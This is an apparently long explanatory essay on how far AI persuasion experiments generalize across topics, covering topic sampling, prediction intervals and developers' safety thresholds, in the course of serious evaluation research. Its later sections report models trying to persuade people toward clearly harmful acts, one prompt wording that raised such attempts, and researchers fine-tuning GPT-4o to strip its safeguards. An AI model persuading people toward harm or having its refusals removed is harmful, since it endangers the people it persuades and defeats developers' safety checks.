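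First, they estimated the effect of the full warning separately for each of the 60 stances, and every estimate showed a reduction in persuasion of at least 2.0 points. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because each stance had only about 25 participants, or roughly eight per group. A raw estimate for one stance would therefore have a standard error of nearly 10 points. Even if the warning worked equally well on every stance, about a quarter of the raw estimates should have shown it increasing persuasion, just by chance. The researchers used a method that pulls each estimate towards the overall average, which is sensible with so little data but also makes it much more likely that all 60 estimates will have the same sign.

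Second, they split the stances at the median of their expected persuadability.

| Stances | Label alone, compared with no notice | Full warning, compared with no notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less persuadable half | +1.1 | −6.2 |
| More persuadable half | −0.8 | −7.6 |

The warning worked in both halves, and the label had no significant effect in either. This is better evidence because each half contained about 750 people. But the warning's effect differed between the halves by about 1.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5, so the warning could be several points more effective in one half than in the other. The "less persuadable" half also comes from roughly the top third of the original pool, so neither check covers the stances on which AI had been least persuasive.

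It is also unclear how much disclosure would reduce persuasion on those stances. It might remove about half of a chatbot's effect, or a fixed amount of about seven points. Both would give nearly the same result for the selected stances. But on a topic where the chatbot moves people by only four points, the first would leave an effect of about two points, while the second would move people about three points away from the chatbot's position.

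### How a narrow set of topics hides the interaction

A narrow set of topics can also make persuasiveness look like a more general trait than it is. If every topic in a test comes from one domain, someone who is persuasive only in that domain will do well on all of them, and the researcher can't tell them apart from someone who is persuasive in general.

In the earlier example, the variance between persuaders is 4 and the persuader-by-topic interaction is 9. Suppose half of that interaction, 4.5, comes from persuaders being better in some domains than in others, and the other half from strengths and weaknesses on particular topics within a domain. In a test that covers only public policy, each persuader's advantage or disadvantage in policy is the same on every topic, so it counts as part of the persuader effect.

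| | Topics from many domains | Policy topics only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent variance between persuaders | 4 | 8.5 |
| Apparent interaction | 9 | 4.5 |
| Expected correlation between true effects on two topics | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Generalizability coefficient with ten topics and 100 conversations on each | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The policy test is more reliable for ranking persuaders on policy, but differences in general persuasiveness account for only 43% of the variance in its average scores, compared with 75% for the test with ten topics from ten different domains. Even an unlimited number of policy topics would raise the figure only to 4/8.5, or 47%.

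Screening topics within a domain can have the same effect. If it leaves only topics with plenty of evidence, a persuader who relies on evidence may do well on all of them, while one who is better at heated moral arguments may never get to make any. The researcher would see a stable ranking and might not realise that screening had removed the topics most likely to change it.

Even on the screened issues in the 2024 comparison, larger models were more persuasive on average, but by an amount that depended on the issue. The study estimated that a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) moved people about 2.9 points further. This advantage had a standard deviation of about 2 points across issues (interval 1.2 to 3.6), so it would be around one point on some issues and five on others.

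Larger models gained more on veterans' healthcare, where all the messages tended to work well, than on affirmative action, where the messages worked less well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the larger models' relative advantage may still be similar across issues, as AI's advantage over people may be. The study covered only ten issues, all ones on which opinions could be shifted and none a private decision, so it could not show how often a smaller model would be more persuasive than a larger one on other kinds of topic.

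## From tested topics to untested ones

Pollsters interview people at random so that a thousand answers can stand for a whole country. Researchers can choose topics in the same way. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, call this topic sampling. It has four steps:

1. Define a population of topics and list everything in it.
2. Draw some of the topics at random. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, recommend 25 to 50.
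3. Run the same experiment on every topic drawn, each with its own treatment and control groups.
4. Fit a hierarchical model to all the results at once.

The model looks like this:

$$\text{rating} = \text{baseline}_{\text{topic}} + \text{effect}_{\text{topic}} \times \text{treated} + \text{error}$$

"Treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group. In the model, each topic has its own effect, and these effects follow a bell curve. Fitting the model gives estimates of the average effect across topics and the standard deviation around it. The estimated standard deviation leaves out the noise that inflates the standard deviation of the raw results.

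### Party cues on 48 policies

Clifford and colleagues tried the method on party cues, which tell people where the parties stand on a policy. For example, a participant reads that Republicans tend to favour importing drugs from Canada and Democrats tend to oppose it, then gives an opinion. Researchers often test such cues on only one or two policies.

Clifford and colleagues used the policy questions that American pollsters asked in 2016 as their population of topics. They searched an archive of polls for words such as "favor", "oppose" and "should", and removed questions that covered the same policy in different words. They then drew 48 policies from this list.

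The effect of a cue had a standard deviation across policies of 0.18 on a seven-point scale, or 3 points on a 100-point scale. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, found the same figure in a similar experiment on 34 issues. Tappin estimates that this variation between issues is a third to two thirds as large as the variation between published studies of party cues. Many of those studies may therefore disagree partly because they asked about different policies.

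The variation was also somewhat predictable. Cues had larger effects on economic policies than on social ones, and smaller effects where people knew more about the policy, according to *Does your study's confidence interval cover the average of the effect sizes?*, a blog post about this research.

The post also raises the question of how anyone can define the population of topics. A list of poll questions contains only what pollsters chose to ask, so it may share some of the bias of a meta-analysis of past studies. This criticism is fair, though random sampling at least stops researchers from picking the topics on the list that suit their theory. The list also changes over time. Only 40% of the 48 policies appeared again in the polls of 2019, so most had dropped out within three years, though Clifford and colleagues take the 40% as a sign of considerable stability.

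A party cue is a single kind of message, so this experiment can't show whether different persuaders have different strong topics.

### What a single topic can show

Most experiments can't cover 48 topics. In *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, Clifford and Rainey (2025) worked out how far off a study of one topic can be as an estimate of the average effect over all topics.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a party-cue experiment on one randomly chosen policy. Converted to a 100-point scale, the usual standard error is about 2 points. It covers the luck of who ended up in which group, but not the luck of which policy the researcher drew. The effects on different policies have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the full standard error is

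$$\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$$

The published interval is therefore only about 55% as wide as it should be, so it contains the average effect 72% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Researchers often choose a topic because they expect a large effect. In one study of party cues, Matthew Levendusky chose issues on which people had weak prior beliefs. Clifford and Rainey represent this choice with a topic whose effect is one standard deviation above the average over all topics. The table shows how often the 95% interval from a single topic contains that average.

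| Participants | Topic chosen at random | Topic chosen for its large effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 51% | 25% |

Larger studies do worse at predicting effects on untested topics because their intervals are narrower but still centred on the effect for one topic. They remain preferable to small studies because a more precise result is better evidence about the topic tested.

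The problem may be worse in research on AI persuasion, where adjusting for people's first ratings makes the results more precise. If the adjusted ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, a study with 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With the same 3-point spread across topics, its confidence interval would contain the average effect only about 55% of the time.

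Spreading the same participants over more topics makes the estimated average much more precise. Dividing the 1,000 people in the party-cue example among 50 random policies would reduce the standard error for the average from 3.6 points to about 2.0. Rainey and Clifford suggest recruiting 20% to 50% more people when using many topics, which is a modest increase for that gain in precision.

How much this matters depends on how similar the effects are across topics. If they were identical, researchers could test any topic, and the margin of error from a single-topic study would be correct. But a study of one topic can't measure that similarity, so the researcher has to assume it or use an estimate from elsewhere.

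Clifford and Rainey still think single-topic experiments are useful. Early in a research programme, a team can choose a topic with a large effect and establish with few resources that the effect exists. It can also avoid topics where people have already heard the message many times. Later researchers can combine several such careful studies.

Inferring the direction of the average effect from one topic requires assuming that effects on most topics have the same sign. This seems reasonable for an AI model that argues the side it is given, but less safe for one that may refuse. GPT-5.2, for example, lowered belief in the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote.

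### The average and the next topic

Even a good estimate of the average effect may poorly predict the effect on a particular new topic. A confidence interval gives the plausible range only for the average, so the range for one more topic from the same population has to come from a prediction interval.

Suppose a team tests an AI model on ten randomly drawn topics, with so many conversations on each that noise is negligible. The mean effect is 12 points, and the effects have a standard deviation of 3. The two 95% intervals are:

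$$\text{average: } 12 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} = 12 \pm 2.1$$

$$\text{new topic: } 12 \pm 2.26 \times 3 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{10}} = 12 \pm 7.1$$

The 2.26 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for the team having estimated the standard deviation from only ten topics. The average probably lies between about 10 and 14 points, but the effect on an eleventh topic could be anywhere from 5 to 19. In the second formula, the 1 under the square root represents the new topic's difference from the average, and testing more topics does not remove it.

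The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of topics, assuming that the standard deviation always comes out at 3.

| Topics tested | Margin of error for the average | Margin of error for a new topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 47 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.9 |

With two topics, the number Chen and colleagues used, the prediction interval is useless. Increasing the number to ten makes it much more informative. Beyond ten, more topics keep improving the estimate of the average effect but hardly help predict the effect on a new topic. A researcher who wants better predictions has to find out why effects differ between topics.

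The version of the formula in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* makes a slightly larger allowance for uncertainty, which would raise the 7.1 points to 7.3. It also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. In simulations reported in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) found that intervals with no allowance for uncertainty in the spread typically contain the new effect less often than they should.

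The difference between the two intervals has caused problems for persuasion researchers before. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might make, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. They found statistically significant average differences between message forms, but the 95% prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, so the form that works better on average would sometimes work worse.

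These studies varied in much more than topic, so the spread in their results doesn't isolate the effect of topic. They also compared forms of message rather than persuaders, and the average differences were small (a typical correlation of about 0.10). A persuader with a large enough average advantage could stay ahead on nearly every topic even if that advantage varied as much as the differences in these studies did.

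### Fixed and random topics

Researchers treat topics as fixed when they want conclusions only about the topics tested, and as random when those topics stand for a larger population. A health ministry worried about what a chatbot might tell people about five particular vaccines should treat those five as fixed, because it isn't trying to draw conclusions about other vaccines. Someone who wants to call the chatbot persuasive about medicine in general needs to treat topics as random.

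The 2026 study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues treats its ten issues as fixed. For its intervals to cover new issues, the analysis would have to treat the issues as random and also let the persuasive effect vary from issue to issue, as the model for topic sampling does.

A rough calculation suggests this change would make little difference to the averages. AI led elite debaters by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. If the true lead varied across issues with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, in line with the earlier estimate for people as a whole, the interval would widen to about 2.7 to 6.5.

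The uncertainty is larger for a single new issue. AI beat people by about six points on average, so with the same spread, the prediction interval for its lead on an eleventh issue would run from roughly two to ten points. But ten noisy results give only a rough estimate of the spread. A standard deviation of 3.5 points would also fit them, and AI would then trail people on about 4% of issues.

The separate results for each issue help because AI led significantly on all ten. But if AI led on only 74% of a large population of issues, it would still lead on all of ten randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. The count of wins alone is therefore not enough to confidently rule out that AI trails people on a quarter of issues. The size of the leads makes this unlikely, but that argument depends on the leads following a bell curve.

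All these figures treat the ten issues as a random sample, but the debaters chose them by vote. A researcher can still fit a model with random topics to a hand-picked set and get an interval. Here, that interval would apply to other issues the debaters might have voted for, a population that is hard to define and that few people care about.

### How far a result can travel

A result extends most easily to another topic from the same population. The prediction interval applies if the researchers drew their topics at random, the effects roughly follow a bell curve, and the conditions stay much the same. A different AI model, audience or format would break the last assumption, and so would a long delay if public debate has changed. The best check is to draw a few more topics from the list and see whether their effects fall inside the interval.

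Topics that a screen removed are outside that population, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Suppose 60% of the topics on a list pass the screen and a persuader averages 12 points on them. Its average over the whole list would be 7.2 points if it had no effect on the rejected 40%, and 12 if it did equally well on them. Testing more topics that passed the screen would not narrow this range.

Testing a few of the rejected topics, chosen at random, would help much more. With the same 3-point spread and negligible noise, ten of them would be enough to estimate the average effect across all rejected topics to within 2.1 points, and across the whole list to within about one point. Screening saves money when a team wants to detect an effect, but estimating a small effect to within two points takes no more people than estimating a large one. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out every rejected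 topic, though ethics may be a better one.

Without such tests, a researcher has to assume either that the screen is unrelated to the size of the effect or that the relationship is known. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some support for the first assumption within British policy, where three models had similar average effects on ten screened stances and 697 others. To estimate the relationship, Clifford and Rainey suggest modelling how effects vary with features of the topics. For example, a team could measure how the persuasive effect changes as initial support rises from 30% to 70%, then extrapolate to topics with 95% support. This relies on the trend staying linear, and the reliance grows with the distance from the tested range.

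A theory may also apply to topics on which its predicted effects are tiny. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, whose 2013 article Clifford and Rainey quote, thought that their theory of how arguments shape opinion should hold on any issue. But they added that opinion on hotly debated issues would be harder to influence, and that attempts might fail. Confidence in the theory therefore doesn't justify expecting a ten-point effect to reappear on a new topic.

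Results are hardest to extend to a domain with a different outcome, such as from opinions on housing policy to donations or investments. The two outcomes may not share a scale, in which case a prediction interval in points has no meaning. A researcher then has to assume that something else carries over, such as the order of the persuaders or the ratio between their effects. Evidence for that assumption would have to come from the same persuaders attempting both tasks.

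The number of domains also matters more here than the number of topics. Suppose a study tested 100 topics in each of three domains, using the same outcome throughout, and the domain averages had a standard deviation of 3 points. The margin of error for predicting the average in a fourth domain would still be about 15 points, because the prediction would be based on only three domain averages.

Older research gives some reason to hope that findings about one outcome will hold for another. O'Keefe and Hoeken combined results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour because an earlier review by O'Keefe had found that the average difference between message forms was about the same size for all three. But the petition experiments showed that similar averages don't mean the same message works best for each outcome.

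### Whether a shared mechanism can replace sampling

Someone who knows why a persuader succeeds may not need a random sample of topics to generalize to untested ones. If AI models persuade people by supplying more facts than humans can, they should be persuasive on any topic where there are facts to supply. Scientists often extrapolate this way, and in principle such reasoning could justify claims about removed topics and other domains, which no formula covers.

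Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders best supports this argument. AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length, and the number of factual claims predicted persuasive effect among the human groups and among the AI groups separately. In conversations with the same number of claims, the remaining gap between unconstrained AI and people was only 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers included both claims and words in one model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

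But all these comparisons use the same ten issues, so while they suggest that a persuader who makes more claims will be more persuasive, they aren't evidence that a topic with more available facts will produce a larger effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why the number of claims matters, and the possible reasons have different implications for new topics. Each claim may persuade a little, more claims may raise the chance of including the argument that a particular person is open to, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If people are impressed by the number itself, AI should do well even where its claims are weak. If success depends on finding the right argument, AI's advantage should shrink on a topic where nearly everybody has the same objection and there is only one good answer to it.

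Results are mixed where researchers have changed the task. The simple version of the mechanism did not predict which strategy would collect the most petition signatures, and AI reduced belief in new conspiracy theories even when it had few facts to use.

The prediction that AI would beat people held when the outcome changed to donations, but perhaps for different reasons. People who had talked to the AI rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven of the persuasion strategies the researchers asked about. The largest gap was 15.0 points, for helping people plan how to act, compared with 10.3 for giving facts about what a gift achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who felt convinced may simply have given the AI high marks for everything. Still, the theory behind the prediction could be wrong even though the prediction was right, so success on donations doesn't show that the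 theory will work on the next task.

The record of earlier theories isn't encouraging either. Persuasion researchers have long expected a message form to work reliably once they specified the right conditions. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that prediction intervals for its effect included both positive and negative values even when several conditions were specified at once.

Researchers could test the claim-based theory by estimating how many relevant facts exist on each topic. They would use some topics to fit the relationship between that number and the persuasive effect, then predict the effect on the other topics before looking at the results. If the theory is useful, these predictions should have smaller errors than predicting the average effect for every topic.

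In the example with ten topics, predicting the average leaves errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If counting facts reduced that to 1 point, the margin of error for a typical new topic would fall from 7.1 points to about 2.4. Ten issues are too few to test this convincingly, but the 697 British stances would be a good set to test it on.

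## What an evaluation of AI persuasion can claim

A test result applies only to the tested topics and others like them, so the choice of topics limits what a developer or a government can claim about a model. Some evaluators need to know how persuasive a model is on average, while others need to know whether it is dangerous on any subject. A test designed for one purpose may be nearly useless for the other.

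### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView as a benchmark for its models. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how GPT-4o and other models wrote arguments like those on the forum, and contractors rated the quality of the arguments. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human baseline.

The test supports only the claim that, on opinions Reddit users had put up for debate, GPT-4o could write a single argument that paid raters preferred to most human ones. The raters weren't the people who held those opinions, so the test couldn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

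OpenAI's test ranked arguments by their ratings, while the later field experiment on the same forum ranked users by how often they changed someone's mind. The AI accounts in the field experiment reached the 98th percentile of real users, and Linch suggests that OpenAI's test therefore underestimated GPT-4o. But about 80% of frequent challengers on the forum had never earned a delta, so even a low success rate puts an account above most of them.

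OpenAI also had two persuasion tests without human participants. As Kowal and colleagues describe them, one AI model tries to get another to donate money (MakeMePay) or to say a particular word (MakeMeSay). These tests are easy to repeat, but they only measure how well a model influences other models on two unusual tasks.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety rules

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the first version, OpenAI graded four categories of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. According to the wording Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, persuasion would be critical if a model could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

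The ChangeMyView test can't establish that or rule it out. A model could write better arguments than 99% of Reddit users and still convince only one reader in ten.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. The company now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't say which criteria persuasion fails. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The AI blogger Zvi found the argument unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

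The 2026 documents follow the new rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users, but its chapters on safety and alignment have none on persuasion. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts both new models at the critical level for cybersecurity, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It assigns no level for persuasion, so these decisions are not evidence that the models are weak or strong persuaders.

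The rules may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because of hacking, not persuasion.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts. Google calls such a threshold a critical capability level. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

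The April update of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three misuse risks. Google introduced a tier for significant but less severe risks, but has not yet defined one for manipulation. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, so it matters a lot how accurately the tests show whether a model has reached one.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models, and that it didn't reach the alert threshold. Google chose the domains where its experts thought severe harm was least unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose topics for a safety threshold, but it is very different from choosing topics where opinions move most easily.

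In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) criticise the statistics comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The average odds of a person changing sides more than doubled with the newer model, but some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the new model really is more persuasive. A doubling may well be the best single guess, but data this noisy are also compatible with no change.

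For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5. The increase isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out a fivefold increase in the odds. To claim that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to show that the whole interval is below it. "No significant uplift" is a much weaker claim, and a smaller study is more likely to produce it.

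Google reported that it couldn't rule out that the 2026 model Gemini 4 Argon was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the list, which doesn't include manipulation. The omission suggests that Google places Argon below its manipulation threshold, but it doesn't show how far below, or on which subject Argon came closest.

### The UK institute and EU law

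The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has done much of the largest public research on AI persuasion. Its researchers worked on both the 2025 experiments on 707 policy stances and the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders. These experiments compare persuaders and estimate the size of effects, so they are good evidence about British policy questions. They don't set a level of persuasiveness at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and ten issues that debaters voted for would be a poor basis for setting one.

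European law sets a harm threshold that researchers can't test directly. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if the practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Experimenters can't ethically let a model do significant harm to participants to test whether it can, so Akbulut and colleagues use small harms as an indicator, such as a participant risking part of a bonus. Here too, the result may not generalize, since a model that can talk people into staking a bonus might not be able to talk them out of their savings.

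They also treat manipulation as harmful in itself, because it bypasses a person's judgement even if it fails. This harm is easier to measure before a model's release, since it depends on what the model writes. But in their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict success, so a regulator can't use cue counts to judge whether a model is likely to cause the outcomes the law is about.

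### Why the average can mislead

The following invented profile gives the persuasive effects of two models in points.

| Subject | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing policy | 14 | 8 |
| Rail ownership | 13 | 7 |
| Pension contributions | 12 | 6 |
| Choosing a supplement | 11 | 5 |
| Stopping a prescribed drug | 4 | 16 |
| Average | 10.8 | 8.4 |

Model A is more persuasive on average and on four of the five subjects. If the safety threshold is 15 points on any subject, only Model B crosses it, on the last subject. If a test left out that subject for ethical reasons, Model A would average 12.5 points and Model B 6.5. Model B would then look about half as persuasive as Model A, even though it is the more dangerous model by this threshold.

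The threshold should probably vary by subject, because a two-point shift in opinion on whether to take a medicine could matter more than a fifteen-point shift on who should own the railways.

Random topic sampling works well for estimating an average but poorly for finding the worst case. If a model crosses the threshold on one topic in a hundred, a random sample of 50 topics will include none of those topics about 60% of the time. The highest score in a large test is also partly luck. If the true effect is 10 points on all 50 topics and each measured effect has a standard error of 4.5 points, the highest measured effect will typically be about 20 points.

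Evaluators who want to know whether an AI's persuasiveness crosses a threshold therefore have to list the dangerous topics in advance and test each one with many people. The result applies only to the topics they thought to include.

### Subjects that nobody can ethically test

No ethics committee would approve a trial on people for some of the most worrying subjects, such as recruitment to terrorism. One substitute is to invent a harmless version of the decision and tell participants the truth afterwards, as Google DeepMind did in its supplement experiments. The debriefing included a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

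Evaluators can also test persuasion in the opposite direction, for example by asking a model to talk people out of extremist beliefs. This is safer, but in the experiments on conspiracy theories, the models that argued best against a theory weren't the best at promoting one.

Using simulated people avoids the ethical problem. An AI model plays the person being persuaded and reports how much its "belief" has changed. But researchers disagree about whether AI models respond to arguments as people do, and this is hard to check on subjects where no human data exist.

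### Measuring willingness instead

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval avoids the question of whether the persuadee's mind changed. Kowal and colleagues built it to measure whether a model will try. An attempt is any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not it works. The test runs as follows:

1. The researchers generate 600 topics automatically and check them by hand. There are 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and clearly harmful acts.
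2. One AI model plays a persuadee who starts at between 0 and 20 out of 100 in agreement with the statement.
3. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade this simulated person.
4. Another AI model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. A separate tool identifies refusals.

The judging model's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The simulated persuadee only gives the tested model something to reply to, so the benchmark doesn't rely on realistic shifts in the persuadee's stated opinion.

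Kowal, Timm and colleagues published the first results in August 2025, in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. Every model tried to persuade when asked to on harmless topics. On clearly harmful ones, even Claude 4 Opus, a cautious model, tried in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. It almost never refused after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards.

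For their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues tested newer models on the clearly harmful topics.

| Model | Tried to persuade |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude but a very large difference to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in 75% of cases when the prompt left out two sentences, one of which told it to persuade as if its life depended on it. Successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed widely. A willingness score therefore applies only to a particular release, setting and prompt, and all the models in the table now have successors.

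Kowal and colleagues give a good reason for measuring whether models are willing to attempt persuasion. On the worst subjects, even a very low success rate could do serious harm, so a developer has reason to want no attempts at all. They also infer that models could succeed on extreme topics, because models have persuaded people on other high-stakes subjects, such as conspiracy theories and vaccination. That inference is reasonable, but results on other topics can't show how often a model would succeed on extreme ones.

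A model's willingness and its ability can also point in opposite directions. In an invented example, Model C attempts 90% of harmful requests and moves people by 2 points when it tries. Model D attempts only 10%, but moves them by 20 points. If refusals have no effect, the averages over all requests are nearly equal:

$$\text{C: } 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8 \qquad \text{D: } 0.1 \times 20 = 2.0$$

The benchmark would rate Model C as far worse. But if someone removes both models' safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o, C's average rises to 2 points and D's to 20. A low attempt rate is evidence that the safeguards work under the tested conditions, but not that the model lacks the ability to persuade.

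### One ability or many

People also disagree about what "persuasive" should cover. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, treats persuasion as a loose group of abilities that includes changing a belief in conversation, mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships, diplomacy and inventing new ideologies. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in this broad sense.

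This is much lower than the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, describe AI in those experiments as "a more capable conversational persuader" than the best-prepared experts they could recruit, and add that training people doesn't appear to close the gap.

Linch accepts the results but calls the setting contrived, and objects that the canvassers asked for only fractions of a pound. People may decide very differently about a large donation. But Linch also thinks experiments may not bring out a model's full ability, partly because researchers can't let it lie freely.

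The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define different universes, in the terms of generalizability theory. Hackenburg and colleagues make a claim about conversations, and their evidence is good within text chats about British policy and one charity. Linch generalises over a much larger set of tasks, most of which no one has tested in a controlled experiment.

The disagreement is about whether success in conversation predicts success at other kinds of persuasion. No one has measured those correlations, either for people or for AI models. The petition experiments give some reason to doubt the link, since the persuaders that changed opinions most weren't reliably the ones that collected the most signatures. But AI outperformed canvassers at both changing opinions and getting donations.

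If persuasion is a set of loosely related skills, Linch's single rating of AI, between "median human" and "median professional", hides as much variation as a single laboratory score does. AI could already be much better than professionals at persuading people in text chats but much worse at diplomacy, and the overall rating would then depend mostly on how much weight each task gets.

### Where the effects outside the laboratory are

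Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory results don't translate into real-world influence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns covered five operations, none of which reached many real people.

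This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in conversation, because an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its advertisements.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot. Suppose a conversation would raise support by ten percentage points among those who reply. Out of 1,000 voters texted, 17 would reply and about two would change sides, raising support in the whole group by 0.17 percentage points. The chatbot could therefore be as persuasive in conversation as it was in a laboratory and still have a barely noticeable effect on the campaign.

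Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also describes attention as a bottleneck, but thinks changing a view somebody already holds is even harder. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which would be a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

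Whether a persuasion result holds outside the laboratory is a separate question from whether it holds on other topics. A chatbot that shifts opinion on housing by ten points in a paid experiment may shift it by almost nothing in unsolicited texts. Testing a hundred more topics on paid participants would not reveal this, and a successful field trial on housing would not show whether the chatbot can persuade people about medicine.

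The two can overlap, because people may answer a text about a school closure but not one about tax policy. Attention also isn't always scarce. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug is already listening, so low reply rates to campaign texts are little reassurance in that case.

### A test that could support a general claim

A better test would have several models argue the same randomly drawn topics in several domains. For example, 12 models could argue topics in public policy, personal finance, everyday health, shopping and private decisions.

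1. For each domain, the researchers publish a list of topics, such as questions that pollsters ask or that people commonly put to advice services. They also publish whatever the ethics review removes.
2. They draw ten topics at random from each list, which gives 50.
3. Each persuadee has one conversation, on a randomly assigned topic, with a randomly assigned model that argues a randomly assigned side. Half of the conversations use a plain prompt and half use one that asks for facts, because the prompt can reorder the models.
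4. Every domain has the same outcomes: a rating from 0 to 100, and an offer to give up part of a £1 bonus to act on the persuader's advice.
5. Every topic has the same kind of control group, which chats with an AI about something neutral.
6. The researchers record refusals, and publish each model's attempt rate next to its persuasive effect.

With 12 models, 50 topics and 25 conversations for each pairing of model and topic, this takes 15,000 conversations. Another 100 control conversations per topic bring the total to 20,000, about the size of the American study by Chen and colleagues. If each participant spends 20 minutes and earns £12 an hour, their pay comes to £80,000 in total, before platform fees and the cost of running the models.

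The earlier invented variances show how well it would work. They were 4 for general differences between models, 4.5 for their strong and weak domains, 4.5 for their strong and weak topics within a domain, and 400 for single conversations:

$$\frac{4}{4 + \dfrac{4.5}{5} + \dfrac{4.5}{50} + \dfrac{400}{50 \times 25}} \approx 0.75$$

Using ten domains with five topics each would raise the coefficient to 0.82 with the same total number of conversations, but the result for each domain would be less precise. Testing six models with 50 conversations per pairing would barely change the coefficient, but would make the estimate of the variance between models much less certain.

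Testing a model against a safety threshold requires an additional test on subjects chosen because they are dangerous. With 400 conversations and 400 controls on one subject, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so a measured effect of 8 points would be clearly below a threshold of 15. Testing one model on five such subjects would take 4,000 conversations, including controls. For subjects too dangerous to test on people, the results would list an attempt rate but no effect.

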